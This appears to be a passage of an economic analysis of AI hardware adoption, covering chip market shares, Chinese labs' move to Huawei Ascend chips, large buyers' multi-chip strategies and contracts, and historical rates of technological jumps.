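
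### Each chip family's share

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022. If three quarters of that comes from TPUs, the TPUs it holds make up about 19% of the total.

| Chip family | Approximate share of AI compute |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's GPUs | More than 60% |
| TPUs held by Google | 19% |
| Amazon's chips, AMD's GPUs, Chinese chips and TPUs held by others | Up to about 20% together |
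| Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA | Not counted |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share at more than 60% and attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. It leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because those companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. The figures are uncertain because most companies don't publish their chip sales. Epoch also compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, which would overstate the share of any family whose software delivers a smaller fraction of that peak.

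### The same silicon and the same arithmetic

TPUs and Trainium show that a company can avoid CUDA if it has enough work of its own to justify writing a compiler. They don't show whether this would work for a new computing paradigm, because they have much in common with other AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes TPU 8t with its N3 process, and the chip uses the same general type of stacked memory as Nvidia's GPUs. According to Jouppi and colleagues' 2026 paper, the features that TPUs now share with other AI accelerators include matrix units, narrow number formats and fast links between chips. A transformer therefore needs new kernels to run on a TPU, but its design can stay the same.

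Google's methods would also be harder to apply to an analog device. Cano's team finds compiler faults by checking whether two versions of a program give nearly identical results. Even correct programs would rarely pass that check on a device as noisy as the Heidelberg photonic chip.

The way Google introduced the TPU might still work for a new kind of device. A hyperscaler could use the device for one large internal task, such as recommending videos, and ignore outside developers at first. The owner would then benefit years before anyone else, but competitors would have time to respond. By the time Google rented out its first TPUs in 2018, Nvidia was already selling GPUs with matrix units.

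## Chinese laboratories and the forced move to domestic chips

Google chose to build its own chips and could still buy Nvidia's GPUs. Chinese AI companies have had much less choice since 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls offer a rough test of lock-in, because companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to switch as fast as their engineers and chip suppliers allow, even if they might otherwise have put it off because the gain was too small.

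The US government has changed the rules several times:

- September 2020: TSMC has to stop making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.
- October 2022: The government restricts exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips.
- October 2023: New rules cover the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia then designs the H20, which has much less computing power.
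- December 2024: The government restricts exports of the stacked memory that AI chips use.
- April 2025: Nvidia now needs a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July the government agrees to grant licences.
- December 2025: President Trump says he will allow sales of the faster H200.

### Ascend and CANN

Each core in Huawei's Ascend AI chips has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler arithmetic on rows of numbers, and an engine that moves data between levels of memory. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes its main parts as a runtime, a library of kernels, a compiler and HCCL, which does the job of Nvidia's NCCL. An add-on connects PyTorch to CANN, and Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore.

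Huawei designed CANN to replace CUDA instead of imitating it. A CUDA programmer describes what one thread does, and the GPU runs thousands of these threads. An Ascend programmer normally copies a block of numbers into the core's buffer, applies one instruction to the whole block and copies the result out. A second program on the server's CPU calculates how to divide the data. A CUDA kernel therefore has no direct equivalent on Ascend, and programmers have to redesign it.

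Other Chinese chipmakers imitate CUDA. Moore Threads offers a tool that converts CUDA source code for its GPUs, and Hygon's software is compatible with AMD's ROCm, which itself resembles CUDA. Imitation makes the first port easier, but it leaves these companies following Nvidia's designs, as it did AMD. Huawei has since moved partway towards this approach, announcing in September 2025 that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would also support GPU-style threads.

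DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a language that works on several companies' chips. According to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), TileLang has supported the Ascend 950 directly since 30 September 2026. This reduces the need to choose between imitating CUDA and replacing it, although TileLang is only for writing kernels.

### Training

Engineers usually measure training efficiency by utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs:

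utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second).

Huawei was the first to train large models on Ascend chips. In 2021, before the export controls on Nvidia's chips, it used 2,048 Ascend chips to train a model with 200 billion weights. Its report *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a later model with 135 billion weights, trained on 8,192 Ascend chips at more than 50% utilisation. By comparison, Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model on Nvidia's H100s.

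To reach that figure, Huawei had to reduce the time chips spent waiting. Engineers had divided the model's 94 layers among groups of chips, and each group needed the results of the one before it. At first the chips were idle about 30% of the time. The engineers cut this to 6.8% by giving each group several smaller pieces of the model and balancing the work between groups.

Pangu Ultra was a relatively easy case because it uses all its weights for every token, so most of the work is large matrix multiplications. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, in which chips constantly exchange tokens. Huawei's first version reached 18.9% on about 4,000 chips, and the tuned version reached 30.0% on about 6,000.

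Huawei also chose the model's shape to suit the chip. Ascend has a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to its memory and link speed, which favours wide layers. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one with 61 layers, which trained nearly 15% faster in simulation than an otherwise identical design with 66. The simulator was fairly accurate, predicting 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. The same process fitted transformers to GPUs, though Huawei varied only the transformer's dimensions.

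Huawei sells the chips, so these figures need some caution. Outsiders also can't easily check them, because Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The paper instead uses a third-party estimate with a margin of 6% either way. An error of that size would turn 50% into 47% or 53%, so it couldn't explain the whole result.

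A more informative test comes from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which worked on a model that Huawei had not designed for Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the institute post-trained the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meaning it trained the finished model further on a much smaller set of data. With the published open-source recipe, utilisation on Ascend 910C chips was only 11.67%.

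The institute found that communication took up about half of the training time. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the matrix unit busy 85–95% of the time, but DeepSeek's sparse attention, which looks up only some of the earlier tokens, ran inefficiently. The kernel that calculates its gradients took 17% of the computing time, and the arithmetic units it used were busy for less than a tenth of that time because the kernel was mostly fetching scattered data. A single training step also launched 206,503 kernels, many of them just to copy numbers or change their format.

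The engineers rearranged the communication, merged small kernels and had an AI agent tune the hardest ones, which raised utilisation to 34.22%. The chip could always have run almost three times as fast as it did with its first software. As with AMD's GPUs, common operations ran well but new ones did not.

This was still not training from scratch, which takes far more computation and keeps a larger cluster running for weeks or months. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports what was probably the same project and, citing the Shenzhen government, puts the cluster at 1,000 chips.

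### DeepSeek's failed run and Zhipu's claims

According to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its next model, R2, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for running models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Ascend was usually criticized at the time for instability, slow links between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek has not published an account, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these problems contributed.

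Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, reports more success, but with a much smaller model. In January 2026 it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend servers with MindSpore, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). GLM-Image was competitive but not the best. On a test of writing English text in images, it scored 95.2%, compared with 98.9% for the best rival listed in *Refining Words in Pictures*.

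The claim about Zhipu's large language model has less support. A Hugging Face post titled *GLM-5* cites Reuters as saying that Zhipu trained GLM-5 wholly on Ascend chips, but adds that the company has not confirmed this. In Zhipu's technical report, also titled *GLM-5* (2026), the chapter on Chinese chips is about running the finished model.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again with its V5 model, using Huawei's Ascend 950 chip as the core of the training system (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). The story comes from industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to a Russian news report, V5 would be the company's first large model to start its training on Ascend (*Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend*,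 2026).

### Running finished models

Chinese chips have done better at running models than at training them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls training far more complex. One reason is that all the chips in a training run have to keep working together. If each chip crashed once every 1,000 days, a 16-chip server running a model would have a crash about every two months, and users would lose a few requests. A training cluster of 8,192 chips would have about eight crashes a day, and each could halt the whole run.

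Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including those of Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon. It stored most weights in 4 bits, which cut their size from about 1.5 terabytes to under 400 gigabytes and let the model fit on one Huawei Ascend server. Zhipu says this server performed about as well as two foreign GPU systems but does not specify which ones, so the comparison is too vague to show how much performance was lost in porting.

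DeepSeek designed V4 to run on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a new way to overlap calculation and communication, tested on both, ran the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing methods did. But DeepSeek at first published only the CUDA version of the code for this method. The paper's description of the training kernels also refers throughout to features of Nvidia's GPUs.

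Yu, who works at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, found that other users still had a lot of work to do. He had to make twelve changes to the serving software's source code to run two versions of the smaller V4 model on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Some faults stopped the program. Others were harder to notice, including one that made several internal signals identical partway through the model and corrupted the answers without an error message. Yu also had to switch off several features that speed up the model, and he wrote a program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash.

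The server worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, requests piled up and each stream ran about five times more slowly. Both models eventually gave correct results, and Yu concluded that the engineering work cost more than the hardware. He tested only one server and deliberately chose difficult models, so simpler ones would probably have caused less trouble.

By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of users on the Ascend 950. It then published the software, DeepInfer, which also runs on Nvidia's GPUs. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports DeepSeek's claim that each Ascend card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. This figure depends on DeepSeek's prices and excludes the cost of the card, so it is a poor measure of compute per dollar. The commercial service is much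 better evidence that the software works.

DeepSeek reached this point just over four years after the first controls on Nvidia's chips and a little under two years after regulators reportedly urged it to switch. The shorter period is the better estimate of how long the work took. That estimate covers only running models on Ascend, and DeepSeek has not yet shown that it can train a leading model on those chips.

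### Other reasons for the delay

Chinese laboratories might have moved slowly even with perfect software, because Ascend chips were weaker than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the 910C peaked at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100. A 910C would deliver about 267 trillion at the Shenzhen institute's final utilisation, while an H100 would deliver 396 trillion if it reached 40% on the same work. At 40%, the 910C would deliver 312 trillion, so software would explain about a third of the difference and hardware the rest.

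The newer Ascend 950DT, intended for training, moves 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 4.8 for Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024. Huawei also can't use TSMC's factories and has limited access to foreign memory. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre. However good DeepInfer is, DeepSeek can't do that until Huawei makes the chips.

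The controls also did not cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia completely. They kept the GPUs they already had, could rent machines abroad, and bought slower versions such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. According to a Reuters report cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Nvidia asked TSMC at the end of 2025 about making more H200s because Chinese demand had jumped. A laboratory that could still get some Nvidia chips had a good reason to use them for training and leave the easier work to Ascend.

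Weak hardware and continued Nvidia supply both make the switch look slower than software lock-in alone would have made it, while publicity makes it look faster. Huawei wants to sell chips, and Zhipu presented GLM-Image as proof that companies can build competitive models without Nvidia or AMD. Shares in several companies linked to Huawei's chips rose by the daily limit after DeepSeek released DeepInfer. *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, an opinion piece in the state-run Global Times, celebrated the release as a breakthrough while conceding that Chinese chips need not match the best foreign ones for now. Failed attempts get much less attention, and the R2 story became public only through unnamed sources.

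### If the new chip were better

Chinese laboratories had to switch to a worse product, whereas a superior device would give buyers a reason to tolerate poor software while programmers improved it. The Shenzhen institute's first software ran at about 34% of the speed of its tuned version. If a new device had three times a GPU's compute per dollar when fully tuned, the same loss would put it about level with the GPU at first. A device with a tenfold advantage would start at 3.4 times the GPU's compute per dollar, so buyers could benefit immediately. These figures are probably optimistic for analog or photonic devices, because Ascend uses ordinary digital arithmetic and runs transformers without changes to their basic design.

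Companies outside China would also be free to wait and leave the early work on a better chip to their competitors. The controls and official pressure gave every Chinese company reason to expect that the others would have to move too, which weakens the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. So it made sense for DeepSeek to publish kernels for Ascend and for Huawei to send engineers to DeepSeek's offices, where, according to Exame, they now take its suggestions for future chips. Companies elsewhere could also move one task at a time, as DeepSeek did when it ran models on Ascend and kept Nvidia's chips for training. If they followed the same order, the new chip would lower the cost of using AI before it lowered the cost of training it.

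## Large buyers and the speed of adoption

Outside China, no government is forcing AI companies to stop using Nvidia's GPUs, so a new chip needs customers who choose to buy it. It might not need many, because a small number of companies buy most of the world's AI chips, and the largest spend so much on them that the cost of porting software hardly matters.

### How few buyers there are

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the data centre revenue. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of the quarter's total revenue. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) gives the three disclosed shares for the first half of the same financial year as 16%,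 15% and 13%. Nvidia doesn't name these customers. A direct customer may be a server builder that sells to several companies, so the percentages don't show who uses the chips.

Sales to data centre customers other than hyperscalers almost tripled in a year, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion a quarter. Demand may be less spread out than this suggests, because some of these customers rent their chips to the same few AI laboratories. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay up to $86 billion to two of them, Nscale and Lambda.

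Capital spending is also highly concentrated among the largest cloud companies. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times. That total includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

Anthropic spent roughly $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $50 million port in the switching rule example would have equaled less than 0.3% of that sum.

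### Why large buyers can move first

Buyers can also coordinate more easily when demand is concentrated. In the earlier example, ten companies that shared software all stayed on the old chip because switching alone would have cut a company's payoff from 12 to 6.

Suppose instead that one buyer accounts for eight of the ten shares of demand. If it moves alone, each of its shares gets 6 from the new chip plus 1 for each of the other seven, or 13, so it gains by moving. The two remaining companies would then get only 4 each on the old chip but 15 each on the new one, so they would follow. If two buyers each had half of the demand, neither would gain by moving alone, but only two companies would have to agree to move.

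No AI company has 80% of the market, but the largest ones depend less on other people's code because they employ their own kernel engineers and run a few models on very many chips. Their decision to switch hardware is more like a single buyer's than that of ten companies waiting for each other.

A large buyer's work on a new device does not necessarily help other companies. The buyer can keep its kernels private, and then the next company has to pay for the same work again. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted by Mint, thinks that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to switch, and that training is harder to move than running finished models. Gil Luria, of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubts that the effort is worthwhile for smaller companies. Concentration among buyers could therefore speed up the first adoption of a new device and still leave a long gap before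 most companies use it.

### Anthropic's four kinds of chip

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It manages these chips as a single pool, using software that sends each piece of work to the chips where it is most productive. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares, Anthropic said that this ability "took years and significant investment to build".

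A buyer with a pool of different chips can get more from them by assigning each job to the chips that do it best. Suppose that, in an hour, one group of chips can do either 100 units of training or 60 units of serving customers, while a second group can do 90 units of either. If both groups split their time equally, they produce 95 units of training and 75 of serving. If the first group only trains and the second only serves, they produce 100 units of training and 90 of serving. A new device could join such a pool even if it did only one job well, and the buyer would not have to port all its software to it.

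The contracts give some idea of how Anthropic divides its spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists nine large deals, and adding them up by type of chip gives:

| Chips | Value of deals | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | $401–426 billion | 51–53% |
| Nvidia's GPUs | $251 billion | 31–32% |
| Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | $110 billion | About 14% |
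| AMD's GPUs | $20 billion | 2–3% |

Anthropic can run its models on any of these chips, and less than a third of the money it has committed is for Nvidia's. This is strong evidence that CUDA does not lock in a large, well-prepared buyer. It is weaker evidence that the other chips are better, because Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, so it may have bought whatever it could get. The figures also mix guaranteed payments with upper limits, and spending is a poor measure of computing power when prices differ.

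Moorhead thinks the main effect is on Nvidia's prices, because a customer that can shift work among four platforms can bargain harder. If he is right, AI companies could benefit from a new device before installing it, because its existence would make Nvidia cut its prices. But Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology, a market research group, argues that more options do not remove Nvidia's advantages in performance, networking and software.

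Even if agents can port kernels in days, as Claude reportedly did for AMD's chips, a company without a mixed pool of chips like Anthropic's would still have to build software to test, schedule and monitor work on several kinds of chip.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

News reports give very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds $417 billion of deals beginning in 2026 and 2027 to $125–150 billion for capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031. Tom's Hardware puts the total of the nine deals at roughly $800 billion.

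CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives an earlier Reuters figure of $518 billion, which came from a confidential draft. The figure covers six partners, and the sums for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD add up to almost exactly that total. Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, leases the machines to Anthropic.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Deals that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last 1 to 20 years |
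| $518 billion | Six partners in the September draft |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus TPUs due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Nine deals in the October filing, including upper limits and estimates |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases on 10 November |

Forlini's range and the total from Tom's Hardware include the same $125–150 billion for later TPUs, so the $240 billion difference between them comes from the deals that begin sooner. Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware counts the contract at its upper limit of $120.5 billion, although Anthropic can cancel much of it. Forlini's date of 31 December 2025 for the $417 billion is probably wrong, because Tom's Hardware reports minimum purchase commitments of only about $55 billion at the end of that year, not counting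 leases.

Anthropic did not give a total for its computing commitments in its October filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. The updated prospectus put the total at $895.4 billion, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*, and the filing of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. The payments extend to 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, so the total is a poor guide to what Anthropic could buy next year.

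### From first deal to large deployment

Several laboratories have added a new supplier recently. The times below run from the announcement of a deal to large-scale use, or to the date the companies planned for it:

| Buyer and chip | Deal | Large-scale use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Trainium | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 months |
| Anthropic, more TPUs | October 2025 | More than a gigawatt planned by the end of 2026 | About 14 months |
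| OpenAI, AMD | October 2025 | First gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026 | 9–14 months |
| OpenAI, Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 megawatts planned in stages through 2028 | Up to 3 years |
| Meta, AMD | February 2026 | First gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026 | 5–10 months |
| Anthropic, AMD | July 2026 | First capacity planned for 2027 | At least 5 months |

The Trainium figure counts from when Amazon's cloud division became Anthropic's main training partner (NBC Los Angeles, *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*). Counting from Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, in 2023, would roughly double the time. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips by October 2025. In its own announcement, Amazon put the system at nearly 500,000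 chips and said it expected a million by the end of the year.

Most of those chips served customers. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evenings and paused during the day, when customers needed the capacity. It could therefore use a new supplier's chips heavily without relying on them for an uninterrupted training run.

*Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*, in Hürriyet Daily News, describes an agreement for up to a million TPUs. This expansion was faster to arrange because Anthropic already used Google's chips, and the planned 14 months are mostly for manufacturing and installation.

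OpenAI needed only about a month to offer a product on Cerebras's chips, each of which takes up almost a whole silicon wafer. The product, a small, fast coding model, was released in February 2026. The rest of the contract extends through 2028 because Cerebras has to build the machines and find places to put them. By July 2026, OpenAI had also been running models on AMD's Helios racks for three months, having started about half a year after its agreement with AMD.

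Meta's order for up to six gigawatts of AMD chips also followed earlier experience with them. AMD said in 2024 that Meta was serving all live traffic for its largest Llama model on the MI300X, less than a year after the chip's launch. At the end of that year, SemiAnalysis was still finding serious faults in AMD's public software. A company that runs one model at enormous scale can fix only the parts of the software it needs, so it can use a chip long before the software is ready for most other buyers.

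According to Mint, Bloomberg has reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs, but the companies had not settled the terms. It is too early to count this as a deployment.

These cases suggest that a large buyer can get useful work from an unfamiliar digital chip within months, but that obtaining the chips in volume takes longer. They are weaker evidence about photonic or analog devices. Buyers who stay with Nvidia move even faster. Hyperscalers put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, and the systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

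### When Nvidia takes over a rival design

A new design can also reach customers through Nvidia. Groq, a start-up, built a chip that keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory. This lets it produce text very quickly, but a large model needs hundreds of chips. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had helped to start Google's TPU project. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. Three months later Nvidia presented a rack of Groq-designed chips meant to work beside its Vera Rubin GPUs.

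If Nvidia made a deal with a photonic start-up like the one it made with Groq, lock-in could speed up adoption. Nvidia could connect the device to CUDA, sell it to existing customers and pay for the software. But it would also have a reason to limit the device to tasks that GPUs do badly, since a cheap replacement for GPUs would reduce its own sales. Groq's licence was not exclusive, so in principle others can still use the technology, but much of the team that understood it now works for Nvidia.

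### Contracts and the money behind them

Large buyers sign contracts years ahead, which can keep them on older chips even after they have ported their software. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up almost exactly that share.

A buyer saves nothing by moving work off a chip that it has to pay for anyway. If a buyer has already committed 80% of its spending, only the remaining 20% can produce savings. In the first example of the switching rule, this would raise the yearly spending needed to recover the cost of a port from $75 million to $375 million. The higher threshold would exclude some medium-sized companies but not the largest laboratories.

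Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI gives Anthropic the most room to switch chips. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At full delivery the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, so ending it would free about $37 billion a year for other chips. The Amazon contract may also be flexible, because it commits Anthropic to spending on Amazon's cloud without specifying how much goes to Trainium. The Broadcom leases are for particular machines and are much harder to redirect.

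Growth weakens the effect of old contracts. If a company doubled its capacity every year and bought only the new device, that device would make up half of its capacity after one year and seven-eighths after three, even if the company kept every old chip. Anthropic aims to double its 3.5 gigawatts next year, according to Muppidi and Huang. But if it switched to a new device, it would have to pay for the old and new chips at the same time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice. If they did, Anthropic would lose the money for a new device and still have to pay for the old chips.

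Suppliers also lend to their customers and invest in them. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the partners buying shares in a $26 billion placement alongside Anthropic's public offering. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, towards Anthropic's lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or installation of their own equipment. Money tied to a particular chip can't pay for a competitor's, which may be why Anthropic says public investors' money would give it more freedom to choose.

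Similar arrangements have helped AMD challenge Nvidia. AMD offered OpenAI and Meta each the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares at almost no cost, if they install enough AMD chips and the share price reaches certain targets. At $200 a share, each package would be worth $32 billion, far more than it costs to port software. This is close to Liebowitz and Margolis's prediction that the owner of a newer product would pay users to switch. Nvidia can pay too, and is providing $105 billion in credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. The maker of a photonic chip would need a very rich partner to compete with such offers.

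Lock-in makes loans for unusual chips riskier as well. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that TPUs are harder to lease to another company than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer companies can use them. For a $63 billion purchase of its equipment, Broadcom therefore promised the lenders that if Anthropic failed to pay and the machines sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, it would cover the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $10 billion outstanding and the machines sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would owe $3.25 billion. An analog device that only one laboratory could program would probably have almost no resale value, so its maker would have to guarantee nearly the whole loan.

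Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has struggled to get enough capacity from them because they increasingly regard it as a rival. If one of them developed a much better device, it might keep most of the units for its own models, as Google did with its early TPUs.

### Factories, memory and power

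Even buyers with money and working software may find no hardware available. Nvidia had $390 billion of commitments for components and manufacturing capacity at the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to memory. About $203 billion of the total is for its next financial year, and demand for its products still exceeds supply. A rival that needs the same memory, packaging or factory lines has to compete with orders that Nvidia placed years in advance.

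Power is also in short supply. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that there was a huge shortage of the power and labour needed to meet demand for AI. Anthropic has looked at converting old coal plants and factories into data centres, and has signed deals with former cryptocurrency miners because they already have land and electricity.

These shortages give programmers time. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If engineers can port a model within that period, the port doesn't lengthen the wait. This seems to be happening with AMD. Anthropic had a first version of its software running on AMD chips before July 2026, and the chips it ordered arrive in 2027. Those are from the newer MI450 series, so engineers will need to rewrite some kernels in the meantime.

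If a device can run today's models but existing factories can't make it, production would probably be the first limit on its adoption. In the earlier example, the wait was four and a half years if construction began only after engineers had tuned the software. A laboratory or hyperscaler could shorten this to three years by paying for the factory before the software was ready. Nvidia has said it may pay its suppliers in advance to help them expand faster, so the practice is familiar, but paying for an unproven process is much riskier than paying for another line that uses an existing one.

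Some new kinds of AI hardware can be made in existing factories. GlobalFoundries, an established chipmaker, manufactures Lightmatter's photonic chips, and Extropic makes its random circuits from ordinary transistors. But thin-film lithium niobate is not a standard material in chip factories, so a device that depended on it would have to wait for new production lines. A device made on existing lines could start production sooner, though it would compete with Nvidia for some of the same suppliers.

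The answer also changes if a device needs a new kind of model. Few buyers would pay for a factory to make Microsoft's optical computer or Extropic's sampling chips before a competitive model existed for them. Research would be the first limit, because factory construction would begin only after the research succeeded.

Power is less likely to be the first limit for a very efficient device. If the device used a tenth of a GPU's energy per operation, a company with 3.5 gigawatts could in principle do ten times as much computing, but only once factories had made enough devices to use that power.

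Early production might also be too small for lock-in among ordinary buyers to matter. If the first factory made 50,000 devices a year and each did the work of ten current chips, its whole output would replace 500,000 chips, half the number of TPUs in Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google. One laboratory could take all of it, and thousands of smaller companies could remain on CUDA without slowing sales. Their dependence on CUDA would limit adoption only when factories made more devices than the largest buyers wanted.

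## From a better device to a jump in compute per dollar

A device with ten times a GPU's compute per dollar would raise the average compute per dollar across all buyers tenfold only once they spent nearly all their hardware budgets on it and ran well-tuned software. The size of the jump would depend on how quickly that happened and how fast ordinary chips were already improving.

### The current trend

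Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

Epoch divides the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so a new chip affects the average only as buyers spend more on it. The average grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch estimates that Blackwell accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, the first in which it appears, and 79% a year later. A new computing paradigm could hardly spread faster, because Blackwell's buyers kept the same supplier and most of their CUDA code.

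Google's TPU v6e spread much less. By Epoch's figures, it offered almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but its share of spending peaked at about 6%. In that quarter, it supplied about 19% of the new computing power. Lock-in was probably not the main reason for the small share, since Google did not sell the chip to other companies. Epoch also values TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's GPUs at what customers pay, which makes TPUs look like better value than they would be to an outside buyer.

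Epoch's figures use peak speeds and purchase prices, so they are only a rough guide to delivered compute per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a longer series, also leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. These costs could greatly reduce the gain from a cheap device. For example, a new device might match a GPU's speed at a tenth of the price but need as much power, space and networking. If chips make up half the cost of computing with GPUs, switching to the new device would raise compute per dollar only 1.8-fold.

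### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 measures of technology, such as ship size, bridge length and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In 20 of them, it found at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 12, at least one jump equalled more than a century of progress and clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these shares as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

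*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average rate of these clear, century-sized jumps at about 0.1% a year for each measure. This rate is of little use for AI chips, because a century of progress at 49% a year would multiply compute per dollar by about 200 quadrillion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million before it neared a basic physical limit on energy efficiency. That would equal only 35 years of progress at that rate. The relevant precedents are therefore jumps of 10 to 100 years, and Grace lists only five events whose clear jumps were of that size.

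Jumps were also much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These 16 measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace found no clear jump in the three measures that took account of cost: the price of books, the cost of removing seeds from cotton and explosive power per dollar. The data for all three are poor, but compute per dollar is more like them than like the size of a ship.

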